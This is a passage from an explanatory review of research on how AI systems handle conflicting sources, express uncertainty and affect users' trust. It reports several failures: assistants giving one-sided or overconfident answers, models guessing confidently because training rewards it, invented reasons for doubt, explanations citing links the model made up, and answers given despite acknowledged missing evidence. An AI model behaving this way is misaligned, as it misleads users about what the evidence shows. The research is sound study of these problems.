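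Running the conflict detector on a model's first answer and feeding the result back to the model worked better. On a set of multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, this led Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to correct 37 of the 50 wrong answers that involved conflicting documents. It also led the model to change 5 of the 171 right answers to wrong ones. In one example of such a change, a model had correctly chosen the option that Singapore bans only the import and sale of chewing gum, then switched because several documents stated that chewing it was also illegal. A model can't report a disagreement in a multiple-choice answer, so the experiment tests whether models settle conflicts better, not whether they disclose them.

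Research assistants that search repeatedly and write long reports can also be misled. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, inserted a single misleading document into the work of several such systems, including Gemini Deep Research. The average share of reports that endorsed the false conclusion rose from 0% to 54.7%. Yet models given the separate task of checking the documents consistently classified them as misleading. *DRNOISE* (2026) likewise reports failures in which the assistant had already found decisive evidence against the misleading document. In those cases, the assistant failed to bring together what it already had, so searching for longer would not have helped.

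For products that people use, the most detailed evidence comes from the August 2025 DeepTRACE audit. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 168 debate questions to nine search and research assistants. They counted an answer as one-sided if it had no statements supporting the position implied in the question or none opposing it. They counted a one-sided answer as overconfident if another language model gave it the highest score for confident wording.

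| Assistant | One-sided answers | Overconfident answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% | 15.2% |
| YouChat deep research | 63.1% | 19.6% |
| Perplexity deep research | 63.1% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5 web search | 69.7% | 16.4% |
| Gemini deep research | 80.1% | 11.2% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% |

In the Copilot row, no answers were overconfident by this definition, but nearly all of them gave only one side. A mild tone can make a one-sided answer seem balanced, so a user who judges by the wording would miss this. A long list of sources doesn't necessarily help either. YouChat's research mode listed an average of 57 sources per answer and cited only about a third of them, so a reader looking for a dissenting document would have many to check.

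The wording of the questions affects these figures. One question was "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", and an assistant that lists reasons has arguably done what the user wanted. But GPT-5's research mode also gave one-sided answers to questions framing the same debate in opposite ways, so two people with opposite assumptions could each be reassured. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) cites a study by Li and Aral, which similarly found that AI search answers tend to use confident language and follow the bias implied in the question.

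### Why training may favour a confident guess

Developers train and compare models with tests that mostly mark answers right or wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this rewards guessing. If a right answer earns one point while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

Their remedy is to charge for errors. Choose a confidence threshold t, deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, and keep "I don't know" at zero. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can then expect

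p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, an error costs 3 points. An answer that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it is worth giving. At 60% the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and the model does better to admit that it doesn't know.

If the two Pokémon documents are equally credible and one of them is right, picking a date at random earns half a point on average under ordinary marking. Reporting the disagreement earns nothing unless the marker accepts it as an answer. Under the new rule with t = 0.75, a random pick would lose a point on average. But "I don't know" would score the same zero as "one document gives 1996 and the other 1989", although the second answer is far more useful to someone who wants to check. To encourage disclosure, a test would also have to give credit for describing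 the conflict.

Developers also train models on people's choices between pairs of answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examined datasets of such choices and found that people were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. Training on these choices could teach a model to leave out its uncertainty even when the tests don't encourage that. The finding is weaker evidence about how models handle conflicting documents, because a rater who dislikes "I'm not certain, but" may still like being told which sources disagree.

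### What developers ask of their models

The companies' written standards, by contrast, favor disclosure. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI ranks a confident right answer best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Its rule of thumb is that models should mention uncertainty when doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. On contested subjects, OpenAI wants its models to describe the significant views fairly, in proportion to their support, and let users reach their own conclusions.

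Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, calls for calibration, meaning that Claude's stated confidence should match how often it is right, and for balanced information on genuinely contested questions. Claude should also respect people's capacity to reason for themselves. The company adds that none of this justifies false balance, and that Claude should generally speak plainly when the evidence is clear.

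OpenAI's ranking doesn't determine whether a model should answer confidently or hedge when the evidence is evenly split. A confident answer is then equally likely to be the best or the worst outcome, and a hedged one is equally likely to come second or fourth. The choice depends on how much worse a confident error is than a hedged one, which a penalty such as Kalai and colleagues' specifies but a ranking doesn't.

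Both companies also want their models to avoid needless hedging, and OpenAI wants answers to be efficient. These goals conflict very little with disclosing a disagreement about a single fact, since giving both Pokémon dates takes about ten words. The conflict is much greater in a long report. If about half of the claims have a document against them, as in Liu and colleagues' test, flagging every one would make it hard to find the few disagreements that could change a reader's mind. OpenAI's rule of thumb is a reasonable way to choose which to flag, but the model has to judge what matters to the user with little information about them.

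### When a conflict is better left out

A model doesn't need to mention every disagreement among its sources. Cattan and colleagues sorted 458 search queries by how the retrieved documents related to one another, and proposed a suitable response for each type of relationship.

| Relation between the documents | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | Answer directly, without adding doubt. |
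| Complementary information | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? | Combine the answers without presenting a debate. |
| Conflicting opinions or findings | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | Report the disagreement and summarise each side neutrally. |
| Outdated information | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? | Use the latest figure. Mentioning older ones is optional. |
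| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Ignore the inaccurate source. |

The *Prison Break* season ran from 4 April to 30 May 2017, but one website gives 30 May as the release date. A model that reported this as a disagreement between sources would describe the websites accurately but mislead users about the programme, because it would present a mistake as a credible alternative. Presenting a fringe medical site as a credible alternative to a large body of research would be even more misleading. Measures that reward balance can miss this problem. The DeepTRACE audit counts an answer as one-sided however strong the evidence for that side is, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats all documents alike.

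There is a good case for settling a conflict silently when one side is clearly weaker, but it assumes that the model can recognize when that is so. Ashkinaze and colleagues' results give little reason to think it can. Sorting the queries was demanding even for people. Two annotators with linguistic expertise judged each query independently and discussed their differences, then a third expert reviewed the result. Cattan and colleagues found that models often responded unsuitably, though prompting them to reason about the type of conflict first improved their answers considerably. A model that mistakes one side of a live dispute for an outdated figure will leave it out, and the user will see an answer as tidy as a correct one.

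A brief reason reduces this risk and adds only a few words. "April 2017 (one site gives the date of the finale)" is still a direct answer, and it shows the user which source the model discounted and why, so she can object if the reason is bad. For some questions, disclosing an exception is more useful than disclosing an opposing view. Liu and colleagues asked the search assistant Perplexity in September 2025 whether we should all get vaccinated, and it answered that vaccination was strongly recommended for everyone. Giving opponents of vaccination equal space would have misrepresented the evidence, but some of the documents Perplexity had retrieved mentioned exceptions, such as severe allergies, that affected readers needed to know about.

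## How can an explanation show where a model's uncertainty comes from?

A model can express doubt as a percentage, as a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", or as an explanation of what in the evidence causes it. Only the explanation gives a user who disagrees specific passages to check. It helps only if it describes both the evidence and the model's uncertainty correctly, and current methods do neither reliably.

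### The same doubt in four forms

The windmill claim shows how much the forms differ. Participants saw the percentage in the table, and the other examples are illustrations.

| Form | Example | What the user learns | What she doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | False, 31% certain | How unsure the model is, if the score is calibrated | What causes the doubt |
| Hedge | I'm not sure, but this is probably false | That there is some doubt | How much, and what about |
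| Two-part rating | False; limited evidence, high agreement | Whether the problem is too few sources or a dispute between them | Which passages matter |
| Account of the evidence | Good sites repay the energy within about three years, poor ones may never do so, and the claim doesn't specify the site | What causes the doubt and where to check it | How much doubt there is overall |

A percentage is the most convenient way to express uncertainty for anyone with many answers to sort. An editor could check every claim with a score below 50%, which she couldn't do with prose. But a score may be more reliable for one kind of doubt than for another. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, built a dataset that separates several sources of uncertainty, including gaps in a model's knowledge and ambiguity in the question. Each family of scoring methods failed on particular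 sources. An editor who sees only the score can't tell whether the method handles that case badly.

A hedge such as "I'm not sure" is easy to read but vague. It could refer to the documents, the verdict or nothing in particular, since models also pick up hedging as a style. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* cites research in which hedges often didn't match a model's measured uncertainty and could even make the model seem more confident than it was.

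An account of the evidence is the only one of the four that a user can check line by line against the documents. It doesn't show how much doubt remains once all the evidence is weighed, so it works best alongside a numerical estimate of that doubt.

### Rating evidence and agreement separately

Expert bodies dealt with this problem long before there were chatbots. Authors for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then use both ratings to choose a level of confidence. A finding from a few studies that agree and a finding from many studies that conflict might both get medium confidence, but readers can tell them apart by the two ratings. More studies would probably help with the first finding, while for the second, someone would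 need to work out why the existing studies disagree.

Many medical guideline panels use a system called GRADE to rate the certainty of the evidence, from high to very low, and, separately, the strength of the recommendation. Panels lower the certainty rating for named reasons, such as a risk of bias, inconsistent results, or studies of patients unlike the ones in question. A doctor who disagrees with a "low" rating can ask which reason the panel applied and challenge it.

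Readers don't always interpret such terms as intended. The best-known research concerns a separate IPCC vocabulary for probability, in which "very likely" means at least 90%. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) tested this vocabulary in 24 countries. Laypeople took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and printing the numerical range beside the words reduced the gap. Readers can also easily misread ratings of evidence, taking "low certainty" that a drug works as evidence that it doesn't, or "high confidence" as a probability, which the IPCC's guidance warns against.

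A chatbot could easily produce such ratings. But if it only counted documents, it would record high agreement between two reports copied from the same press release, and the rating would hide their shared source, which the user needed to know about.

### How CLUE builds an account of the conflict

The uncertainty explanation in the windmill example came from CLUE (Conflict- and Agreement-aware Language-model Uncertainty Explanations). *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* introduced the method, and the paper's peer-reviewed version appeared in July 2026. CLUE takes a claim and two documents, and the possible verdicts are that the documents support the claim, refute it or are neutral.

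CLUE first converts the model's scores for the three verdicts into probabilities that add up to 1 and computes their entropy, u = −Σ p ln p, the measure behind the windmill's 31%. For probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, this is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The maximum for three verdicts is ln 3, or 1.10 nats. So this model counts as highly uncertain even though it gives one verdict a probability of 60%.

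Entropy ignores which verdict has which probability. Suppose a model gives "supports" a probability of 0.6, "refutes" 0.3 and "neutral" 0.1. The main worry is then that the documents contradict the claim. If the values for "refutes" and "neutral" are swapped, the main worry is that the documents don't settle the matter, but the entropy is still 0.90. An even split between "supports" and "refutes", with "neutral" ruled out, has a lower entropy of 0.69, even though the model has no preferred verdict. A user therefore can't tell from the score what kind of doubt she is dealing with, which the rest of the method is meant to show.

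CLUE next looks for links between passages. A language model gives each token (a word or part of a word) a set of weights that determine how much the token draws on other tokens. Each of the model's attention heads computes its own set. CLUE finds the head in the last layer that matters most for the verdict and takes its weights between the claim and each document, and between the two documents. It averages the weights in the two directions, then uses a standard clustering algorithm to find groups of strongly connected tokens. Neighbouring tokens within a group form a span, and a pair of spans from different texts forms a link. The link's importance is the average weight within it.

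Another model, GPT-4o, then uses the claim and both documents to label each link as agreement, disagreement or unrelated. The researchers also tried Qwen2.5-14B for this step, which made the explanations slightly worse but removed the need for a commercial service.

Finally, the original model writes its verdict and an explanation based on the three most important links. The simpler version of CLUE puts the links and their labels in a prompt with three worked examples. The other version adds *attention steering*, which changes the model's attention weights as it writes. In 100 heads, it multiplies the weight on every token outside the chosen spans by 0.01 and rescales the result. If the spans started with 20% of a head's attention, they end up with 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01), or 96%. To choose the heads, the researchers measured entropy on 300 examples while switching off one head at a time,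 and kept the 100 whose removal changed it most.

### Where the account goes wrong

These steps help explain some of the odd points in the windmill explanation. The researchers inspected 150 links from health claims and found that 105 contained spans of only two tokens. In 35 links, at least one span was incomplete or meant little by itself, such as "D" for "vitamin D", or "is not". The fragment "expended to" in the windmill explanation's third point is typical. Clipping could also have separated "will 'never generate' the energy invested" from the "No" at the start of the headline.

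Another explanation in the study by Warren and colleagues concerned a claim about support for background checks on gun buyers. It linked "support" in the claim to "owners" in a document and presented the link as a reason for greater certainty, even though it described the two words as "seemingly unrelated". A user can easily dismiss this link, but she learns nothing about gun owners' opinions by doing so.

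Labelling mistakes also reach the user. GPT-4o labelled 129 of the 150 links correctly, and the explanations mentioned 13 of the 21 it got wrong. In most of the errors, it labelled an agreement as unrelated, often because one of the spans was incomplete.

A more basic problem is that the prompt never includes the entropy score, so the model has to explain how certain it is without the measurement that the user sees. CLUE also selects links by their importance to the verdict rather than their effect on entropy. In the version without steering, the measured uncertainty therefore has no influence on the explanation. This may be why the tea bag claim has a score of 73% beside three reasons for doubt.

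The worked examples may add to the confusion. In the example about the remark credited to both Churchill and the Rev. F. W. Cole, the sample explanation ends with the conclusion that the disagreement "lowers my overall certainty and supports predicting False". Disagreement between two sources is a reason for doubt, but not in itself a reason to think the claim false. A model that imitates this example will mix the reasons for its uncertainty with the reasons for its verdict, and a user may not know which she is contesting.

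### Does the explanation mention what changed the model's certainty?

To test faithfulness, the researchers inserted a random adjective before a noun, or a random adverb before a verb, and measured how much the entropy changed. For example, if an added word changed the probabilities from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, the entropy would drop from 0.90 to 0.61, a change of 0.29. They then checked whether the word appeared in the explanation the model wrote for the altered text. A faithful explanation should mention words that cause large changes more often than words that cause small ones.

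The experiment used 600 items from each of two datasets, with 12 altered versions of every item. HealthVer pairs health claims with short scientific extracts, and DRUID pairs claims with documents from various websites. The results are correlations between the size of the change and whether the explanation mentioned the word, so 0 means no relationship. "Plain prompt" means the model had to find the conflicts and agreements itself.

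| Model and dataset | Plain prompt | CLUE, prompt only | CLUE with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, HealthVer | −0.028 | 0.006 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DRUID | −0.080 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
| OLMo-2-13B, HealthVer | −0.100 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| OLMo-2-13B, DRUID | −0.130 | 0.014 | 0.099 |
| Gemma-2-9B, HealthVer | −0.105 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| Gemma-2-9B, DRUID | −0.120 | 0.043 | 0.098 |

CLUE did better than plain prompting in every row, but a correlation of 0.1 is very weak. Mentions account for only about 1% of the variation in the entropy changes (0.1 squared). If half of the inserted words had a large effect and the explanations mentioned half of them all, a correlation of 0.1 would mean that the explanations mentioned 55% of the influential words and 45% of the others.

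Four of the six results with steering were statistically significant at the 1% level. However, with 7,200 altered texts per row, a correlation of little more than 0.03 is enough to reach that level. The calculation also treats the 12 versions of each item as independent, which probably overstates the strength of the evidence.

Two further experiments on HealthVer produced higher scores. With three documents instead of two, plain prompting with Qwen scored 0.08 and CLUE with steering scored 0.13. With a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the scores were 0.12 and 0.18. So plain prompting isn't always worse than chance, and the choice of model may matter about as much as the method.

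A high score on this test would not show that an explanation describes a word's effect correctly, because the test records only whether the explanation mentions the word. An explanation would still pass if it claimed that a word raised the model's certainty when the word had lowered it. Whether a word raised or lowered certainty is often what matters most to someone trying to contest the reasoning.

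The explanations also left out many of the links they were supposed to describe and added others. In the main experiment, they mentioned between 8% and 44% of the supplied links, and between 20% and 83% of the links they mentioned were not among those supplied. The reasoning model mentioned as many as 67% of the supplied links, but 64% of the links in those explanations were its own additions. A reader cannot tell which points came from the model's attention and which the model made up while writing.

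The researchers also scored explanations by whether a separate language model judged that they implied the verdict. This is a strange requirement for an explanation of uncertainty. The three points about tea bags would probably fail it because they all count against the verdict, yet a user would most need to know them before publishing that verdict.

### What readers thought of the explanations

Twelve native English speakers, recruited through the crowdwork site Prolific, ranked explanations for 40 claims. Each claim had three explanations, one from plain prompting and one from each of the two versions of CLUE. Each participant ranked the explanations for ten claims on helpfulness, coverage, consistency, lack of redundancy and overall quality.

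*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* reports that participants ranked an explanation from CLUE first about twice as often as one from plain prompting. But each comparison included two CLUE explanations and only one from plain prompting, so random rankings would put a CLUE explanation first about 67% of the time. Participants did so 68% of the time for overall quality, 73% for helpfulness and 76% for lack of redundancy, so CLUE may have had a small advantage on the last two.

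Average ranks, where 1 is best and 3 is worst, give a fairer comparison. For overall quality, the average ranks were 1.97 for plain prompting, 1.91 for CLUE without steering and 1.93 for CLUE with steering. The researchers suggest that greater faithfulness makes an explanation seem somewhat worse, because the steered version was more faithful but ranked slightly lower. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference amounts to about two places in total over 120 rankings, and the steered version ranked better on helpfulness, coverage and lack of redundancy.

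The participants also agreed little with each other. Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), was below 0.16 in 18 of the 20 groups of rankings. The researchers attributed this to the difficulty of the task and to individual differences. Many of the explanations may also have been about equally good or bad.

None of this shows that the explanations help people make better decisions. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), separates plausibility, faithfulness and *utility*, which means whether an explanation helps someone achieve a goal, such as deciding more accurately. The raters were told to judge the explanations and not the claims, so their rankings are evidence about plausibility. An explanation can seem helpful because it is fluent and cites the documents, even when it leads the reader to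 accept a wrong verdict. The 208-person windmill experiment is a better test of utility because it asked people to decide whether to rely on the AI.

### Scaling up from two documents

The researchers tested CLUE only on open models with 9 to 14 billion parameters, which are small by the standards of popular chatbots. CLUE needs a model's attention weights, which companies don't normally provide for their commercial systems, so a user of such a system would have to rely on the company to run it.

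The number of documents is also a limit. Two documents and a claim make three pairs of texts to compare, and three documents and a claim make six. The researchers point out that the method can handle more documents without any change. But YouChat's research mode listed an average of 57 sources per answer, which would make 1,653 pairs with a claim. A short explanation could cover only a tiny fraction of them, and the main problem would become choosing which conflicts to include.

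### When the evidence is missing

CLUE explains conflict and agreement between existing passages, so it cannot show that a needed passage is missing. For the Lagan Valley claim, the verdict explanation included the fact that the documents give no figure for ancient woodland. The uncertainty explanation left this out and listed a sentence about woodland in general as direct support for the whole claim, including the part about ancient woodland.

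Missing evidence calls for a different response from conflicting evidence because the user may be able to supply it. Dey, Ounis and McDonald (2026) illustrate the difference with football coaches in *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering*. A model may never have learned who coaches Forest Green Rovers, an obscure club, so it should search for the answer. It has probably learned the names of several Chelsea coaches, so it should work out which one is current. They propose estimating both kinds of uncertainty from the model's internal activations. Their preliminary experiment used existing general uncertainty scores to decide when to search, so it didn't test whether activations can separate the two.

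*U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) divides uncertainty into finer categories. It starts from lists of words that express doubt or certainty and finds the corresponding directions in a model's activations. It then measures how strongly each token in the model's reasoning trace points towards ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence or general doubt. Pushing the activations in these directions made models hesitate even on simple questions, which suggests that the directions affect behaviour. The method could show that a model's doubt about Lagan Valley comes from missing information, but not that the missing information is a figure for ancient woodland.

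In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) train a model to match its confidence to the evidence it has. They give the model the same question with different selections of documents, sample several answers for each selection, and record how often the model is right. Suppose it succeeds 90% of the time with one selection and 30% with another. A confidence of 60% in both cases would be correct on average but wouldn't show that the second selection lacks something important. Training on each selection separately teaches the model to distinguish them. On questions that require facts from three paragraphs, this reduced Qwen3.8-27B's Brier score from 0.182 to 0.092. The output is still only a number, and the method requires retraining the model on questions with known answers.

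Methods that don't need access to the model's internals are less precise. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several kinds, including asking the model how sure it is and comparing its answers over repeated attempts. Variation between attempts reveals doubt but not its source. A user can get a rough idea of the source by removing one document and asking again several times. If the verdict changes consistently, the document probably mattered, regardless of the explanation given.

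The simplest way to get an account of missing evidence is to ask the model for one. *Verification Behavior Across Five Qwen2.5-Instruct Checkpoints* (2026) uses a prompt that tells a model to state when its information is insufficient, list what is missing, ask the user for it, and give no judgement until it arrives. Anyone can type such an instruction into a chatbot. For Lagan Valley, a good reply would say that the figure for ancient woodland is missing, and a user who had that figure could provide it.

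Models are not good at noticing missing facts without help. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026) tested AI systems on eligibility cases, some of which lacked facts needed to decide them. When one fact was missing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's NotebookLM were each right only 7% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 wrongly declared people ineligible in 94 of the 139 incomplete cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact. GPT-5.2 did best of the unmodified models, getting 70% right when four facts were missing. Newer models may do better, but the pattern is worrying because a single missing fact is also the hardest gap for a user to spot.

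A model can also correctly identify a gap in its evidence and still answer as if the gap weren't there. *EvOrderBench* (2026) gave models that process images some frames from a video and asked which of two actions came first. In some cases the frames established only one of the actions. Even when they had correctly judged that this was so, five of the six instruction-tuned models still put the actions in order between 69% and 100% of the time. One reasoning model produced a statement that no frame showed the second action, then answered that the first came earlier. A user who reads both statements can raise an undercutting objection, that the frames don't support the answer. If the product shows her only the answer, she has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

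## Does telling people that a model is unsure improve their judgement?

Hedges and confidence scores clearly change how much people trust a model's answers, but it is less clear that they help people judge those answers better. To help users tell right answers from wrong ones, a warning has to lower their trust in the wrong answers more than in the right ones, or prompt them to look for evidence that does.

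### Hedges placed at random

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) asked 404 people difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers, with linked sources, from a fictional AI search engine. One of these groups saw no hedges, another saw some answers with a first-person hedge ("I'm not sure, but…"), and the third saw some with an impersonal hedge ("It's not clear, but…").

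Participants who saw first-person hedges had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and got more questions right than those who saw no hedges. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

The researchers placed the hedges at random on right and wrong answers, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. An exploratory analysis suggests that accuracy rose because participants accepted fewer wrong answers. They could have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, or they could have trusted the model less in general. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing how many right answers they also rejected.

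A little algebra shows when general distrust pays. Suppose that a model is right on a share q of yes-or-no questions, and that a user agrees with a share a of its right answers and a share b of its wrong ones. Her own accuracy is then

q × a + (1 − q) × (1 − b)

because disagreeing with a wrong "yes" gives the correct "no". If the model is right 90% of the time and she accepts 80% of its answers regardless of merit, she scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. If hedges reduce her acceptance to 70% across the board, her score falls to 66%. With a model that is right half the time, the same loss of trust would make no difference, and with a worse model it would help. The gain that Kim and colleagues measured may therefore depend partly on how many wrong answers they included.

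A random hedge can also help people tell right answers from wrong ones indirectly, by prompting them to look elsewhere. Participants could open the linked sources, and someone who did so after reading "I'm not sure" might find that the answer was wrong.

This might also help explain why the impersonal hedge had less effect. "I'm not sure" expresses doubt about the model's own answer, which suggests that another source might have a better one. "It's not clear" can sound as if medical knowledge itself is uncertain, in which case there is little point in looking further.

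### When doubt improves discrimination but not answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) directly measured how well people could tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. In their first experiment, 122 people each read a model's answers to 40 questions, with the explanations the model gave by default, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers and did not show to participants.

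The measure of discrimination was the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model and type of question | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of participants' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
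| GPT-4o mini, short answers | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models had usable information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but their explanations conveyed little of it. Participants' estimates of the answers' accuracy were less well calibrated than the models' confidence, and on the multiple-choice questions they were generally too high.

In a second experiment, the researchers prompted the models to write explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and showed them to another 179 people. People's confidence was lowest for "not sure" and highest for "sure". The wording was again independent of the model's actual confidence, so to estimate the effect of calibrated wording, the researchers analysed only the judgements where the two happened to match. In this subset, participants' calibration and discrimination were better than with the default explanations.

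This is good evidence that informative hedges do more than lower trust. But it is a simulation, because nobody used a system whose hedges were consistently informative. Users of such a system might learn to pay more attention to the hedges, or might stop noticing them.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped participants tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones, but it didn't make their own answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, where participants also chose an answer themselves, they followed the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Steyvers and colleagues say accuracy didn't improve because participants lacked independent knowledge.

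The type of question may explain part of the contrast with the medical experiment. A user who correctly rejects the model's answer to a yes/no question is left with the right answer, whereas with four options she still has three to choose from. Kim's participants could also open sources. Recognising that an answer is doubtful can help someone contest a model's reasoning even if she has no better answer, because she can withhold judgement or ask for better grounds.

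### Doubts made to order

The second experiment also varied the length of the explanations. Longer ones raised people's confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", and the statistical analysis gave moderate evidence of no difference between the two.

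Some hedged explanations also gave irrelevant or mistaken reasons for doubt. One physics question asked what two carts have in common immediately after they collide and stick together. The correct answer is velocity. Told to sound unsure, GPT-3.5 wrote that the carts might have different velocities "before and after the collision", which is irrelevant to a question about the moment after it. A longer version suggested that the carts might be moving in different directions, although they are stuck together.

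Because the model was told to sound unsure, it gave reasons for doubt as well as adopting a doubtful tone. A user who knew some physics could easily rebut those reasons, but doing so wouldn't change the model's actual confidence, which was unrelated to them. A user who knew no physics might reject a correct answer because of them, so the short statement would have been safer for her.

### What calibration can and cannot do

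*How to Explain in XAI?* (Fregosi, 2025) describes a study, then under review, in which well-calibrated confidence scores made people's decisions more accurate. The scores made people less likely both to follow wrong advice and to reject right advice, which a general fall in trust could not do. Miscalibrated scores, such as high certainty in a wrong answer, made decisions worse.

Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score may not help users decide which answers to check. If a model is right on three answers in four and attaches "75%" to all of them, its score is calibrated but identical for right and wrong answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that current models have this weakness to a lesser degree. It cites a score based on how much a model's answers vary in meaning when someone repeats the question, which had an average AUC of 0.79 across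 30 combinations of models and tasks.

That is well above chance but leaves a lot of overlap between right and wrong answers. In the paper's illustration, a model with a well-calibrated score starts with an error rate of 25%. To reduce this to 5% by withholding its least certain answers, it has to discard over half of its right ones. Out of 100 answers, 75 of them right, it would keep fewer than 38 right answers and about two wrong ones. A user who ignores every answer with a low score also loses right answers in this way. It is better for her to treat a low score as a reason to check, because checking can recover right answers she would otherwise discard.

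Another difficulty with a verbal hedge is that people have to judge from it how much to trust the answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* also tested how often people would rely on answers introduced by different phrases.

| Phrase before the answer | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| While there is some uncertainty, I would guess | 16% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
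| I'm fairly sure it's | 68% |
| I'm pretty confident it's | 84% |
| I'm completely sure it's | 92% |

All the reported percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences may be due to chance. The large differences are still a warning to developers. Reliance differed by 32 percentage points between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident", two phrases that look interchangeable, so a model that switched between them for variety would change how much people rely on it. If a model's answers began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and were right 40% of the time, the hedge would be accurate, yet almost everyone would disregard the answers. The figures measure how phrasing affects reliance, but not whether the answers people rejected were right or wrong.

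### What people do in ordinary conversations

Participants in experiments know they are there to judge answers. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied chatbot users who had not been asked to do so. They analysed 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message, from two collections of conversations that users had shared publicly or agreed to release. In 368,644 of these pairs, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could be checked.

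A language model labelled each of these responses as accepting, checking or challenging. Challenging meant disputing the answer or proposing another. This is slightly broader than contesting because it includes users who said the answer was wrong without giving a reason. Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers and carried on without visible doubt after the rest.

Users were slightly more likely to check or challenge an answer, rather than accept it, when its wording was uncertain (relative risk ratios of 1.10 and 1.04). A ratio of 1.10 means that if 100 users checked an unhedged answer for every 700 who accepted it, 110 would check a hedged answer for every 700 who accepted it. Strongly confident wording was also associated with slightly more challenging (1.08), so hedging was hardly a distinctive cue to challenge an answer. In conversations that began with a request for technical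 help, users checked hedged answers more (1.08) but challenged them less (0.86).

These are associations, because nobody assigned the hedges at random. Models may hedge more on difficult questions, where users would have queried the answer anyway. A user who is already sceptical may also push the model into hedging. Biswas and Lin adjusted for the opening topic, the length of the answer, the model and the position in the conversation, but not for the difficulty of each question. They also didn't assess whether the answers were right, so it is unclear whether users directed the extra checking at answers that were wrong.

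The automated labels add to the doubt about such small effects. Only one person reviewed a sample of them, agreeing with 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" ones, and nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model missed. The labelling model read the chatbot's answer as well as the user's reply, so a hedge in the answer could have influenced the label. The word lists that detected hedges were less accurate. A reviewer agreed with 72% of about 20 flagged answers.

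The study's clearest finding is that about 31.9% of the answers appealed to research, experts, reports or some other authority, while 1.33% contained an explicit web address. The word lists overcounted appeals to authority, and a rough correction lowers the ratio from 24 to 1 to 16 to 1. The saved conversations may also lack source panels that users saw on screen. Even so, answers that invoked an authority were hardly more likely than others to contain a link. A user who doubts a claim that begins "research suggests" often has no source to open and can check it only by asking the model that made it.

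Links were associated with more scrutiny than hedges were. In an analysis with coarser controls, answers containing a web address had ratios of 1.73 for checking and 1.86 for challenging. This doesn't prove that links cause scrutiny, because people inclined to question answers may ask for links more often. But it doesn't support the worry that users take a link as proof and stop asking questions.

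How often users checked or challenged the chatbot also varied widely between conversations. In the top tenth of those with at least five relevant exchanges, they did so at least 70% of the time. The average of 28.7% therefore combines people who rarely question a chatbot with people who usually do, and a hedge may well be redundant for the second group.

### A range, a gap and a disagreement

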